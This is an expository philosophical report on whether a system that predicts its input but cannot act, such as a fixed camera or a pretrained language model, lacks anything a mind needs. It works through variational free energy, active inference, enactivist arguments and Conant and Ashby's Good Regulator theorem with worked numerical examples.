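# Is prediction without action enough for a predictive-processing mind?

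## Predictive processing, active inference and what it means to lack action

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind which hold that the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of what causes that input. Most defenders add that the brain moves the body to make the input match the prediction, which they call active inference. Suppose one system watches the feed from a fixed camera over a street forever and gets steadily better at predicting it. A second system has the same feed and machinery but can also turn the camera. Does the first system, which predicts but cannot act, lack anything that a mind needs?

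Engineers at Meta have built something close to both. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions attached. During training, patches of each clip were hidden, and the network had to predict an abstract summary of what was missing rather than details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. With a small classifier added, it scored 77.3% on a test of recognising motions. It also achieved a 44% relative improvement over the previous best system at predicting what a person filmed in a kitchen would do next. The team then trained a second, smaller network that also takes a robot's action as input and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. Less than 62 hours of robot recordings were enough for arms in two laboratories to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, though neither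 laboratory had contributed any data.

Either side can cite these proportions. The system learned almost everything it knew about the visual world from watching. But before it trained on the 62 hours, it had no input for actions, so it could not compare the results of different movements. Even those hours were recordings, and the network chose none of the movements in them.

### Free energy and its two terms

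The theories start from a generative model, a model of how hidden causes produce observations. For the street camera, the hidden causes are people, cars and weather, and the observations are frames of video. The model consists of a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state s before any frame arrives, and a likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of an observation o if the world is in state s. Their product is the joint probability p(s,o). A prediction error is the difference between the input the model predicted and the input that arrived. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how reliable a signal is and so determines how much weight its errors get.

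Surprise, in this literature, is a technical quantity and not a feeling. It is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation. To calculate it a system would have to add up p(s,o) over every possible state of the world, a sum that Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls obviously intractable. The standard way round is to work with a different quantity, variational free energy:

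F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here q(s) is the system's current belief, the probability it gives to each hidden state. The term p(s|o) is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the model and the observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Free energy is therefore never smaller than surprise, and equals it when the system's beliefs match the exact posterior. The system cannot compute p(s|o) or p(o), but substituting p(s,o)/p(o) for p(s|o) removes both from the formula. F becomes the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(s,o), which requires only the system's beliefs and its generative model.

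A small example shows what each term does. Suppose the camera faces a house whose owner is equally likely to be home or away. The model gives a lit window a probability of 0.8 if the owner is home and 0.2 if not. The window is lit. The model gave that observation a probability of 0.5 overall, so the observation's surprise is 0.693. If the system keeps its fifty-fifty belief, the divergence from the exact posterior (0.8 home, 0.2 away) is 0.223, and free energy is 0.916. Revising the belief that the owner is home to 0.8 removes the divergence and lowers free energy to 0.693. Further revision cannot lower it, because −ln p(o) does not contain q. The system that can turn the camera could also point it at a streetlamp that its model gives a 0.9 probability of being lit. If the lamp is lit, the surprise of the new observation is only 0.105.

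Perceptual inference reduces free energy by changing beliefs, which reduces the divergence term. Active inference changes the input, so it can also reduce the surprise term. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, assign the two terms to perception and action in the same way. Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, writes that perception makes the agent more like the world, while action makes the world more like the agent.

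All this holds the generative model fixed, but a passive learner can adjust its model to give higher probability to the sort of thing it keeps seeing. This lowers its average surprise, which equals the entropy of the source (how unpredictable the feed is in itself) plus the divergence between the source and the model. Learning can reduce the divergence to zero, but it doesn't change the entropy, which only a system that affects its own input can lower. The fixed-camera system therefore lacks something in an exact sense, because it can't reduce its average surprise below the entropy of its source. The mathematics doesn't establish whether this is a *mental* lack.

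Definitions do not help much either. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, an introduction to a collection of essays, list "predictive control", the ability to change one's input to fit one's predictions, among seven features they treat as necessary to predictive processing. That excludes the fixed-camera system by stipulation. They also note that some authors, especially the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, use "active inference" for every process that minimises free energy, including perception, as well as in a narrower sense. In the broad sense, the fixed-camera system already performs active inference, so the question does not arise. It does arise in the narrow sense, which is used from here on, of reducing free energy, actual or expected, by choosing actions that change the input.

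The free energy principle, Friston's general theory, cannot decide the case alone either. On Ramstead's account, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings will look to an observer as if it minimises free energy. His examples include rocks and trees, so the principle does not distinguish minds from other things. He also grants that the principle is mathematics that no experiment could falsify; experiments test the models that researchers build with it. Kenny goes further and separates active inference from the principle altogether, treating active inference as the ordinary statistical problem of inferring a distribution over one's future sensations.

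### How a prediction is supposed to move an arm

Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, proposed that the motor cortex sends predictions of proprioceptive signals (sensory signals about the body's position and movement) rather than the commands to muscles that textbooks describe. They started from the observation that the fibres descending from the motor cortex resemble the backward connections in the visual cortex, which modulate activity more than they drive it. This would be odd if the fibres carried commands, because a command pathway should drive activity.

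*Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes the mechanism. Nerve fibres carry signals about the muscle's length, and how fast it is changing, to the spinal cord, where they and the descending prediction cancel to the extent that they match. Any remaining difference drives a motor neuron, which contracts the muscle and so changes the incoming signal. Once the signal matches the prediction, the net force is zero. Precision acts as the gain on this loop, so a more confident prediction produces a stronger correction for the same error.

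If the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm while the arm is at rest, the result is a prediction error. *The Anatomy of Inference* lists two remedies for such an error: update the expectation, or move until the data fit it. Wiese and Metzinger explain how the brain comes to move the arm instead of dropping the prediction. For movement to begin, the brain must lower the precision of the evidence that the arm is still, which amounts to attending away from it. Otherwise that evidence would correct the prediction before the reflex could fulfil it.

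The evidence for this account is suggestive, but the clinical signs also fit other accounts. Parr and colleagues point out that the primary motor cortex has few cells in the layer where prediction errors are thought to arrive from below, as expected if the spinal cord had already dealt with them. They interpret the exaggerated reflexes that follow damage to the descending pathways as the result of a gain set too high. But researchers who favour the closely related equilibrium-point hypothesis explain the stiffness that follows a stroke by a lowered threshold for muscle length. In optimal control theory, the brain still issues motor commands, and it uses a second model to work out which command will achieve a given goal.

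An action can do more than fulfil a prediction. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes goal-directed action, which changes the world to fit a prediction, from epistemic action, which samples the world to learn more. Shivering until one's temperature returns to 37°C is goal-directed. Turning the camera to see whether the owner's car is in the drive is epistemic. A system can look where it expects support for its current hypothesis, where that hypothesis is most likely to fail, or where two rival hypotheses predict different things. Each of these requires it to predict what it would sense if it moved, and the fixed-camera system has no use for such predictions.

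The difference matters because an agent that acted only to fulfil its predictions would favour monotonous surroundings. A camera pointed at a blank wall delivers an almost perfectly predictable feed, and an animal in a dark, silent room receives similarly predictable input. One reply is that an organism's model already includes its needs. A fish "expects" water, in the sense that its model gives low probability to the sensations of being on land, and an animal that expects to be fed will find the dark room more surprising the longer it goes without food. Another reply is that an agent which acts to test its model has a reason to leave the room whatever it expects to find outside. On either reply, active inference involves more than turning a camera to an easy target, as the system in the worked example above did. The agent has to compare policies, or courses of action, by their expected results,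 which can include gaining information.

### Prediction in a language model

Large language models are the best-known predictors that cannot influence their own input, at least during pretraining, the long first stage of their training. The model reads text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure computes the surprise of the actual next token, given the ones before it, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that surprise. The model's predictions do not change the text it reads. If it gives "dog" a 90% probability but the next word in the document is "cat", it makes its next prediction from the text with "cat".

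This is why G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, describe pretrained models as passive. The model never encounters the consequences of its outputs and cannot affect the distribution it is learning, so it has no incentive to model what its outputs would bring about. Their account also includes the entropy floor. Many continuations of a text are plausible, so the model has to spread its probability among them, and it can do nothing to narrow the range. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, instead stress the lack of choice. Current generative models, they write, cannot choose what to attend to, read or ignore, and cannot direct their own learning. A learner can have this kind of choice without influencing the source it learns from, as when a student picks which library books to read but has no influence on what they contain.

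*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) likens the training stream to the experience of a person whose only sensory input is overheard conversation, which switches at random every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. Such a person could learn a great deal about the world but could not ask anyone to repeat themselves.

Kenny argues that an organism has to predict its future sensations in much the way that a language model predicts text, but that different things drive the predictions. The language model's predictions come from the preceding text and the statistics of language, while the organism's come from its history and a requirement that its future sensations stay within the range typical of its survival. So p(o) is both a forecast and a standard that action has to meet in the organism, but only a forecast in a pretrained language model. Someone who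 thinks the fixed-camera system lacks a mind might think so because it can't move its camera or because it has no stake in what the camera shows. Adding a motor would let it move the camera but would not give it that stake.

"Passive" describes how a system learns in pretraining, and leaves open what it can do later. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely to imitate an expert's recorded experiments. When they let it run its own experiments, it discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in its training data. Chatbots also go through further training after pretraining, and in use they read back every token they produce. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the passivity of language models is mostly a matter of degree. A later section discusses whether reading one's own output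 counts as acting.

### Three kinds of passivity and three claims about action

This report uses "lifelong passivity" for the condition of a system that has never influenced its input. Examples are the fixed-camera system and a language model throughout pretraining. No human is a clear example, because even a foetus affects its input by kicking.

Keeping still may not amount to lacking action. A woman sitting with her eyes fixed on a page can switch her attention from the print to the conversation behind her without moving. On the predictive-processing account, attention adjusts estimates of precision, which changes how much the same input influences her beliefs. Some authors count this shift as covert action, so on their view she is not passive.

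Lost action is the condition of someone who moved about for decades and no longer can. The extreme case is complete locked-in syndrome, in which every voluntary muscle is paralysed, including those of the eyes, but the person may still be conscious. Unlike the fixed-camera system, such a person had a lifetime of acting to learn from and may still be able to direct her attention. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, makes a similar distinction about the senses. The thesis that thinking requires the capacity to sense *now* is stronger than the thesis that it requires having had that capacity at some time. A person who could still think after losing all her senses would refute only the stronger thesis.

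Three claims about action also need to be distinguished. The constitutive claim is that action is part of what it is to have a mind, so a system without it has no mind, however well it predicts. The developmental claim is that a mind cannot come into being without action, though it might continue without it afterwards. Similarly, a child needs to grow up among speakers to learn a language, but being among speakers is not part of knowing one. The evidential claim is that action supplies evidence that nothing else can. For example, someone might never find out which tap feeds which pipe in a house by only watching the plumbing, but could find out in a minute by turning the taps. Taken alone, the evidential claim has no bearing on whether a passive system has a mind, because everyone with a mind lacks some evidence too.

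The claims also vary in scope. Chalmers distinguishes theses about human beings from theses about all possible thinkers. He further distinguishes the thesis that *all* thinking partly consists in processes involving motor action from the much weaker thesis that some thinking does. Even if no human infant would develop a mind without moving, some other kind of thinker might.

Evidence against one claim may not count against another. A paralysed adult who goes on thinking would refute the claim that thought needs bodily movement at the time of thinking. Her case would not be evidence for or against the developmental claim, because she developed in the usual way. It would also be compatible with the constitutive claim if she could still direct her attention and attention counts as action. A network that learned a good model of the physical world from video alone would count against the view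 that learning such a model requires acting, but someone who holds the constitutive claim could still deny that the network has a mind.

The following sections keep these distinctions because much of the dispute comes from blurring them. For example, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue in *Generating meaning* that embodied agents can intervene on their worlds and so constantly test their best models, which is the evidential claim. They then call the bedrock this provides "essential to the development of genuine understanding", which appears to be the developmental claim. A reader who takes "essential" to mean that understanding partly consists in such intervention has moved to the constitutive claim, and the remark about testing models does not support that step.

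## The view that a predictive mind must act

Karl Friston and many who build on his work hold that a predictive mind has to act. They argue from the mathematics of free energy, from what makes anything meaningful to a creature, and from what a generative model is for. These three arguments often appear together, but each supports a different conclusion, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

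### Staying alive and keeping surprise low

An animal can survive in only a small share of the conditions it might find itself in. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, bases the argument from free energy on this fact. In this argument, the states that a certain kind of animal has to occupy have a high probability, and all others have a low one. For a human being, a body temperature near 37°C then has low surprise and one of 10°C has very high surprise, so staying alive amounts to keeping surprise low. The nervous system cannot calculate surprise because it has no access to this distribution. Instead, it has to estimate the conditions the animal needs, use the estimate as a prior, and reduce free energy. This works only if the estimate is roughly right and the animal can act to get from a bad state to a better one, as a cold lizard does when it moves to a warm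 rock.

The arithmetic is the same as for the lit window in the previous section. Suppose the chill the lizard now feels has a probability of 0.1 under its model, so that surprise is 2.30 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), and the lizard's beliefs diverge from the exact posterior by 0.5 nats. Free energy is the sum of the two, 2.80. Working out that it is sitting in the shade can lower the lizard's free energy only to 2.30. If it crosses to the rock and feels a warmth that has a probability of 0.6 under its model, surprise falls to 0.51, and so does free energy once the lizard updates its beliefs about where it is.

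*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) derives the need for perception from the need for action, whereas most people would say that perception comes first and action depends on it. Free energy is a good guide to surprise only when the gap between the two is small, and perception keeps it small. *Perception and self-organized instability* contains the same derivation. Suppose the lizard reaches the rock but keeps the beliefs it had in the shade, which now diverge from the exact posterior by 2.5. Surprise has dropped to 0.51, but free energy has risen to 3.01, so a lizard that went by free energy would mistake a good move for a bad one. If perception exists to prevent such errors, the fixed-camera system is preparing for actions it never takes.

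The lizard's model is fixed in these calculations, but a system that cannot move can still lower its surprise by learning, as described in the previous section. If the lizard stayed in the shade for weeks and revised its model until the chill had a probability of 0.6, its surprise would fall to 0.51, the same as if it had crossed to the rock.

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, argue that learning to expect a harmful state is not enough. Someone with a temperature of 39.8°C who accommodated the fever by coming to expect it would not live long. She needs to change her temperature, for instance by going to the doctor. The paper therefore measures surprise against the states that the body needs, which learning does not change, rather than against what the person has learned to expect.

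The answer works, but it narrows the argument's conclusion to the claim that staying alive requires action, and leaves open whether modelling the world does too. Surprise relative to a learned model measures how well a system predicts, while surprise relative to a body's needs measures how well the body is doing. Only the second kind requires action to reduce it. The fixed-camera system has no such needs. It may record a blizzard that its model gave a very low probability, but the blizzard doesn't endanger it, and it can improve its model without moving.

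The action that keeps an animal alive also doesn't have to involve much of a mind. Sweating regulates body temperature, and people sweat in dreamless sleep. Nurses and machines may take over an intensive care patient's feeding, breathing and temperature control, but nobody supposes that she has less of a mind for each task they take over. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, point out that researchers can describe even two pendulums swinging in step as inferring each other's hidden states. They call this "mere" active inference, because a pendulum cannot change its relation to its surroundings. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions according to the free energy they expect to result. Their example is a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards nutrients. If a bacterium can meet the demand for action, the demand applies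 to living things in general. A conclusion about minds needs a further premise, for instance that only living things have minds.

### Meaning and bodily need

The argument from meaning is meant to supply that link between life and mind. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo and colleagues grant that brains and generative AI both use generative models. The difference, in their view, is that an organism's model has to control the interactions that keep the organism alive. It must therefore capture what the organism will sense if it acts, which ties the model to a body and a world. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary of the contrast, organisms learn their models by engaging purposefully with their surroundings and predicting the outcomes.

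This view combines the idea that action tests a model with the idea that bodily need gives a model its purpose. Either can be present without the other. A laboratory robot might run experiments without needing anything, and a barnacle has needs but very few ways of testing a hypothesis. The claim about need is more distinctive than the claim about testing, which the previous section discussed, because it would explain why things matter to animals as well as how animals come to know about them.

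Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) explain how this could work in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. Giovanni Pezzulo and Paul Cisek co-wrote both papers. The brain receives signals from inside the body and infers a hidden state that would account for them, such as hunger, cold or fatigue. It also predicts what the body will need and prepares for it, a process called allostasis. These preparations range from reflexes such as sweating to plans such as buying an umbrella. Events count as good or bad depending on whether they help keep the body in order or disturb it, so an organism has a standard of success from the start. Engineers usually have to give an AI system its standard in the form of a reward function. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that joy, sadness and hope may also be inferred bodily states, which would make bodily regulation the source of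 emotional significance too.

Their main illustration is a robot that hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A child has handled and dropped things before she learns the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something she already knows. Designers of current robots often reverse this order, starting with a language model and then trying to connect its words to cameras and grippers. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, similarly stress that living things learn by exploring, which gives them informative feedback from their surroundings. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) extends the idea to morality, proposing that a creature's regard for itself can expand to include others.

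Kiverstein and colleagues go further and identify meaning with relevance to an agent that has needs and concerns. They start from an old difficulty in AI. A system with a large internal model has to work out which of the many things it knows bear on the present situation, and it can't search through all of them each time. On their account, animals avoid this problem because they perceive their surroundings in terms of their needs from the start. To have needs of its own, a system must have what they call autonomy. It must consist of processes that keep one another going and would break down without that mutual support, and it must regulate its dealings with the world to avoid that breakdown. In this sense, sugar is good for a bacterium whatever an observer thinks. By this definition, correlation between a system's internal states and the world is not enough for meaning, so a passive predictor's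 states mean nothing to it, however accurate they are. The definition doesn't rule out machines. Kiverstein and colleagues think that self-sustaining habits of movement might play the role in a robot that metabolism plays in an animal.

This could be a claim about where meaning comes from or about what meaning is. Suppose engineers scanned the brain of a woman who had handled cups all her life and built an artificial network with the same structure. The network has never touched anything. If understanding "fragile" depends on one's history, the network doesn't understand the word, even though it would make the same predictions as the woman and use the word just as well. If understanding depends on present structure, the network does understand the word, and so would any system that reached the same structure by watching. If understanding depends on having something at stake, whether the network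 understands depends on whether it is now at risk of anything.

*Generating meaning* contains phrases that support different answers. Its claim about the "development" of understanding suggests that understanding depends on history or structure, whereas its emphasis on life-sustaining interaction suggests that understanding depends on stakes. The answer affects what evidence could count against the view. If understanding depends on structure, whether a passive learner can acquire that structure is an empirical question, and a later section discusses the evidence from models trained on video. If understanding depends on history, no test of the network's abilities could show that it understands, which makes the claim impossible to refute but also hard to support.

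The version about stakes is weak for a different reason. People understand many things that are not at stake for them. A vet knows what cold does to a lizard, although it doesn't affect her in the same way. A defender can reply that the vet has needs of her own, and that someone to whom nothing had ever been good or bad could not grasp what "bad for the lizard" means. This may be true of the evaluative part of understanding, but it is much less plausible for the rest. A system with no needs might still grasp that the lizard's muscles slow down as it cools, or that a cup will break if it falls. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that image-recognition systems appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes, and language models some understanding of language. If they are right, understanding comes in parts, and an argument from bodily need would show at most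 that passive systems lack one of them.

The neuroscience that Pezzulo and colleagues assembled in 2026 is mostly relevant to how thinking originated. Rats have "grid cells", each of which fires at many places arranged in a regular lattice as the animal moves about. The brain areas involved also respond to positions on non-spatial scales, such as the pitch of a sound that a rat controls with a lever, the size and probability of a reward offered to a macaque, and the competence and popularity of fictional characters whom human participants learned about. Pezzulo and colleagues infer that abstract thought may reuse machinery that evolved for getting around. If so, movement explains a good deal about how human thinking evolved. But this machinery is also reused in thought while the body sits still, which is evidence that a thinker doesn't need to be moving at the time.

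Some of the same evidence complicates the claim that each individual has to act to learn. Grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has ever navigated. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and researchers recorded 109 of them while holding a worm still. The activity went through patterns corresponding to seven states of movement, including going forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues describe such systems as largely preconfigured, with action calibrating them against the world. On that description, part of an animal's model comes from evolution, which shaped the nervous systems of ancestors that did act, rather than from anything the animal has watched or done in its own life. A designer might be able to build the same head start into a passive learner.

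In July 2026 the authors wrote that it is unclear whether the mainly passive way of training AI will run into fundamental limits. They allowed that active and passive learning may arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space, and that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. This is much more cautious than calling embodied intervention "essential", but it isn't a retraction, because they remain more doubtful about values than about domains like space. People's care for others and their adherence to ethical constraints draw on bodily and emotional systems, and the authors ask whether designers could add such capacities late in an AI's development or would have to ground them from the outset. They also use "passive" to mean that someone else selected the training data, so a system could stop being passive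 in that sense by choosing what to read, without acquiring a body or any needs.

### The case for building action into AI models

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical argument. It comes from a group led by Rajesh Rao, who helped develop predictive coding as a model of the visual cortex in the 1990s. The group observes that language models learn by prediction, as the brain does, but lack a separate part that chooses actions and signals them to the predictor. They cite recordings from mice in which upcoming movements influenced almost all areas of the cortex, including areas that textbooks label sensory. From activity in most of the recorded regions, researchers could decode a movement 25 milliseconds before it began.

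The theory of active predictive coding holds that every area of the cortex computes two functions. One predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The other, called the policy function, selects an action that suits the current state and task. Each function feeds its output to the other, so together they produce a chain of predicted states and actions. The brain can use this chain to keep track of the world while the body moves, or run it internally to plan. Motor areas also send out efference copies, which are internal copies of their commands, so that other areas can anticipate the sensations a movement will cause.

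Rao and colleagues illustrate what a model without this arrangement lacks by imagining a language model asked to buy ripe avocados. It can produce the sentence "This avocado is soft", but it has never pressed one gently and felt it give. They conclude that its grasp of softness is superficial and rests on associations between words. But the model lacks both a sense of touch and a hand to move, and the example doesn't separate the two. If somebody else pressed the avocado into a person's open palm, she would feel the softness without having chosen any movement. The example would support the need for action only if choosing the pressure added something to the feeling. It may well do so, since a person who squeezes harder can learn how the resistance changes, but then the argument is again about testing rather than meaning.

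Rao and colleagues anticipate the reply that language models already act, because each token they generate can count as an action (a later section examines this). They call such outputs "pseudo-actions" and object to them on two grounds. Training a predictor to earn rewards makes it a less faithful model of its data, and it also mixes up what the system senses with what it does. In the group's own models, keeping the two separate made it easier to reuse a world model for new tasks. They therefore propose a hierarchy of networks that predict states, each with its own policy network. The language model could be part of this hierarchy or sit outside it and receive its summaries.

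They expect a system of this kind to hallucinate less, because it could check its predictions against actual outcomes and reject any that violate basic physics. Greater reliability would be a good reason to build one, but it would not show that the original predictor had no mind or no understanding, just as seeing better with glasses does not show that someone was blind without them. The proposal is also compatible with learning most of the world model by watching and adding actions later, as the engineers at Meta did.

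### Models for guiding action

The last argument concerns what a generative model is. Many philosophers think of it as a kind of map inside the brain. A map shares some of the terrain's structure, so a traveller can use it to find her way. She can also consult it at home, and she can go wrong by relying on it where it doesn't fit the terrain. In *A tale of two densities* (2019), Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston argue that this picture misdescribes active inference. They defend a reading based on the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which treats cognition as something an organism does in its surroundings rather than as building an inner replica of them.

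Their case rests on the two probability distributions in the free-energy formula. They argue that the organism's internal states encode its current belief, q(s), but that nothing in the brain encodes the generative model. Instead, the organism *enacts* the model by behaving in ways that keep bringing about the observations the model makes probable. In active inference, the generative model also includes policies, so the joint probability is p(o,s,π), where o is observations, s is hidden states and π is a course of action. Estimating the state of the world is then one step in selecting a policy, and a system that only made such estimates would carry out only part of the process.

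On this view, a generative model specifies what ought to be the case for a creature of a certain kind. For example, nothing in the outside world corresponds to the movement of a hand until the organism makes it, so an expectation that one's hand will move is not a copy of anything. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) similarly argues that these models are economical descriptions, shaped by what an agent values, of how actions relate to perceptions, rather than accurate maps.

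Bruineberg makes the same point with a man in a shower that is far too hot. If his brain were a scientist that only sought the most probable explanation of its data, it would conclude that he is standing under scalding water, and further experiments would confirm this while he continued to burn. Instead, he has to treat being scalded as extremely improbable for a creature like him and act to make the water comfortable. Bruineberg therefore calls the brain a "crooked scientist", because it is committed in advance to the theory that it is alive and is ready to manipulate the evidence to make that theory true.

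In Bruineberg's view, skills and social practices set standards for action alongside the need to survive. A philosopher may skip dinner to finish a paper, and her bodily needs do not determine how she ends a sentence. A footballer sees a gap between two defenders as somewhere to run, but may see the same gap differently when his team is defending a corner. Bruineberg takes from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty the idea that a creature's most basic awareness of itself is a sense of what it can do, an "I can" that comes before any "I think". He writes that reliance on action is "not accidental, but constitutive for the being of the agent".

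The shower example does show that prediction alone is not enough to change one's situation, but the man also needs to know that the water is hot and which way the tap turns. If he has shampoo in his eyes, he may first have to feel for the wall. Bruineberg accepts all this and regards finding out about the world as auxiliary to improving one's situation. Even so, that inquiry has to be unbiased. In the standard model that Ramstead and colleagues reproduce, separate components specify how likely each observation is in each state, how states change with actions, and which outcomes the agent prefers. Only the preferences need to be optimistically biased. A man with the same bias about which way the tap turns would stay in the hot water. So a model that exists to guide action can still represent the world, and it usually guides action better if the representation is accurate.

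Ramstead and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that an organism's internal states resemble the world and that the organism exploits this resemblance, but they add that action establishes and maintains it. Friston is also an author of *Neural representation in active inference*, in which Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues take a middle position. They propose that different organisms may use different sorts of generative model, some that predict the outcomes of actions and others that explicitly reconstruct the surroundings. They write that organisms use their models to get around in the world and "not (or not solely) to understand it", which allows that the models may also serve understanding.

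It is also hard to draw a conclusion about passive systems from the enactive reading. Deleting the policies from p(o,s,π) leaves p(o,s), which is still a generative model, of the kind that the previous section used for the street camera. Ramstead and colleagues grant that the map-like reading is accurate for some other Bayesian theories, but object to applying it to active inference. The fixed-camera system therefore has a generative model, though not the kind their theory describes. To show that it has no mind, they would need to add that minds run only on the action-guiding kind. Bruineberg's "constitutive" claim leaves the same gap, because it doesn't settle whether every mind belongs to an agent. That is the point in dispute, since hardly anyone would deny that an agent must be able to act. When he turns to experience, he suggests only that if active inference has a felt side, it will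 include something like "I can move to improve".

Bruineberg has a further argument about learners in particular. An active-inference agent needs to expect a good world, one in which showers are comfortable. The actual world contains plenty of uncomfortable showers, so an agent that learns the statistics of its actual surroundings will never get the right priors. This is a real limit on a system that learns from whatever it happens to encounter. But the remedy Bruineberg quotes from Friston and his colleagues is to "marinate an agent in the statistics of an optimal world" that parents and teachers have arranged. In robotics, they add, someone shows the machine how to do the task. That sounds a lot like learning by watching selected examples. Bruineberg himself thinks of the learner as an apprentice who takes part in a practice rather than only watching. Still, if selected examples can supply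 the right expectations, a passive learner could acquire them too, though it couldn't act to make them come true.

Some enactivists doubt that the free-energy framework can support their view at all. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two of their objections. The first is that living things have histories in which they change in kind, as in metamorphosis or learning a skill, while a system that keeps returning to a steady state loses the trace of its past. The second is that an agent regulates its relation to its surroundings but they don't regulate it in return, while the mathematics applies only to systems whose interactions are symmetrical. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too soon to give up on combining the two approaches, but they acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has built the models that would answer the first objection. If the critics are right, the enactive view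 of mind might survive, but the mathematics would no longer support it. Ramstead and colleagues draw further support from outside the free-energy literature, citing a 1970 theorem that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

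## The argument that models exist for the sake of control

The theorem that Ramstead and colleagues cite comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that nothing can control a system both successfully and simply without modelling it. Until then, they wrote, people had treated modelling as one possible aid to control among others. They concluded that the brain, in so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

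The theorem proves less than its title suggests. Neither it nor the stronger results that followed support the view that models exist for the sake of control, although that view seems only a short step away. If the view were right, the fixed-camera system, which models a street but controls nothing, would have a model without doing what models are for.

### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with three sets of events. S contains the events in the system to be regulated, R contains the regulator's responses, and Z contains the outcomes. Each combination of a response and a system event produces one outcome, so Z is a function of R and S. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The movements of the bird and the gun belong to S, events in the hunter's brain belong to R, and Z includes hits and misses.

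The obvious measure of success would be how often the outcome is a good one, such as a hit. Conant and Ashby mention this measure but use another, the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it applies even when one can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible, given how often each system event occurs. The regulator is a set of conditional probabilities, p(R|S), which specify how likely each response is given each system event. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from S to R, which means it has exactly one response to each system event.

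Suppose that S takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, that R can take the same values, and that Z = S + R modulo 3 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 3). If the regulator always responds with 0, Z equals S, so the three outcomes are equally likely and H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Always responding with 1 or always with 2 gives the same entropy, since it only changes which event leads to which outcome. If the regulator follows the rule R = −S modulo 3, it responds to 0 with 0, to 1 with 2, and to 2 with 1. Z is then always 0, so H(Z) is 0.

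The proof rests on the lemma that if an optimal regulator varies its response to the same system event, all those responses must lead to the same outcome. Suppose two of them led to different outcomes. One outcome would be at least as probable overall as the other, and the regulator could more often choose the response that produces it. Shifting probability from an outcome to one that is at least as probable always lowers entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In the example, suppose a regulator responds correctly when S is 0 or 1 but tosses a fair coin between R = 1 and R = 0 when S is 2. Z is then 0 with probability 5/6 and 2 with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.650 bits. If the regulator always chooses R = 1 when S is 2, entropy falls to 0.

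An optimal regulator can still be random if several responses have the same effect. If the example also allowed R = 3, which has the same effect as R = 0, a regulator could choose between them at random without changing H(Z). Conant and Ashby remove this randomness by choosing one of the equivalent responses to each system event and giving it probability 1. The result is a function from S to R, which completes the proof.

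### Where the theorem falls short of its title

Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator, but their proof covers only the simplest of the optimal ones. They concede this in their comments on the theorem, where they call the others unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the mathematician John Baez and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had both noticed the gap. Baez found the hypotheses and conclusion so unclear that he had to guess at the core of the theorem and state his own version.

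A more serious problem is that the theorem requires very little of a "model". Suppose the outcome in the example were Z = S × R. A regulator that always responded with 0 would keep Z at 0, which gives Z the lowest possible entropy. A constant response is a mapping from S to R, so this regulator counts as a model of the system, although it does the same thing whatever the system does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reject the theorem as evidence of modelling for this reason. Conant and Ashby themselves admitted that there seem to be as many definitions of a model as anyone could want, so one might make the claim in their title true just by adjusting the definitions.

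Wentworth adds that the regulator in the proof has direct access to S. In the modulo-3 example, it receives S and returns −S, so it never has to infer S. According to predictive processing, the brain infers hidden causes from ambiguous sensations, and the proof leaves out this inference.

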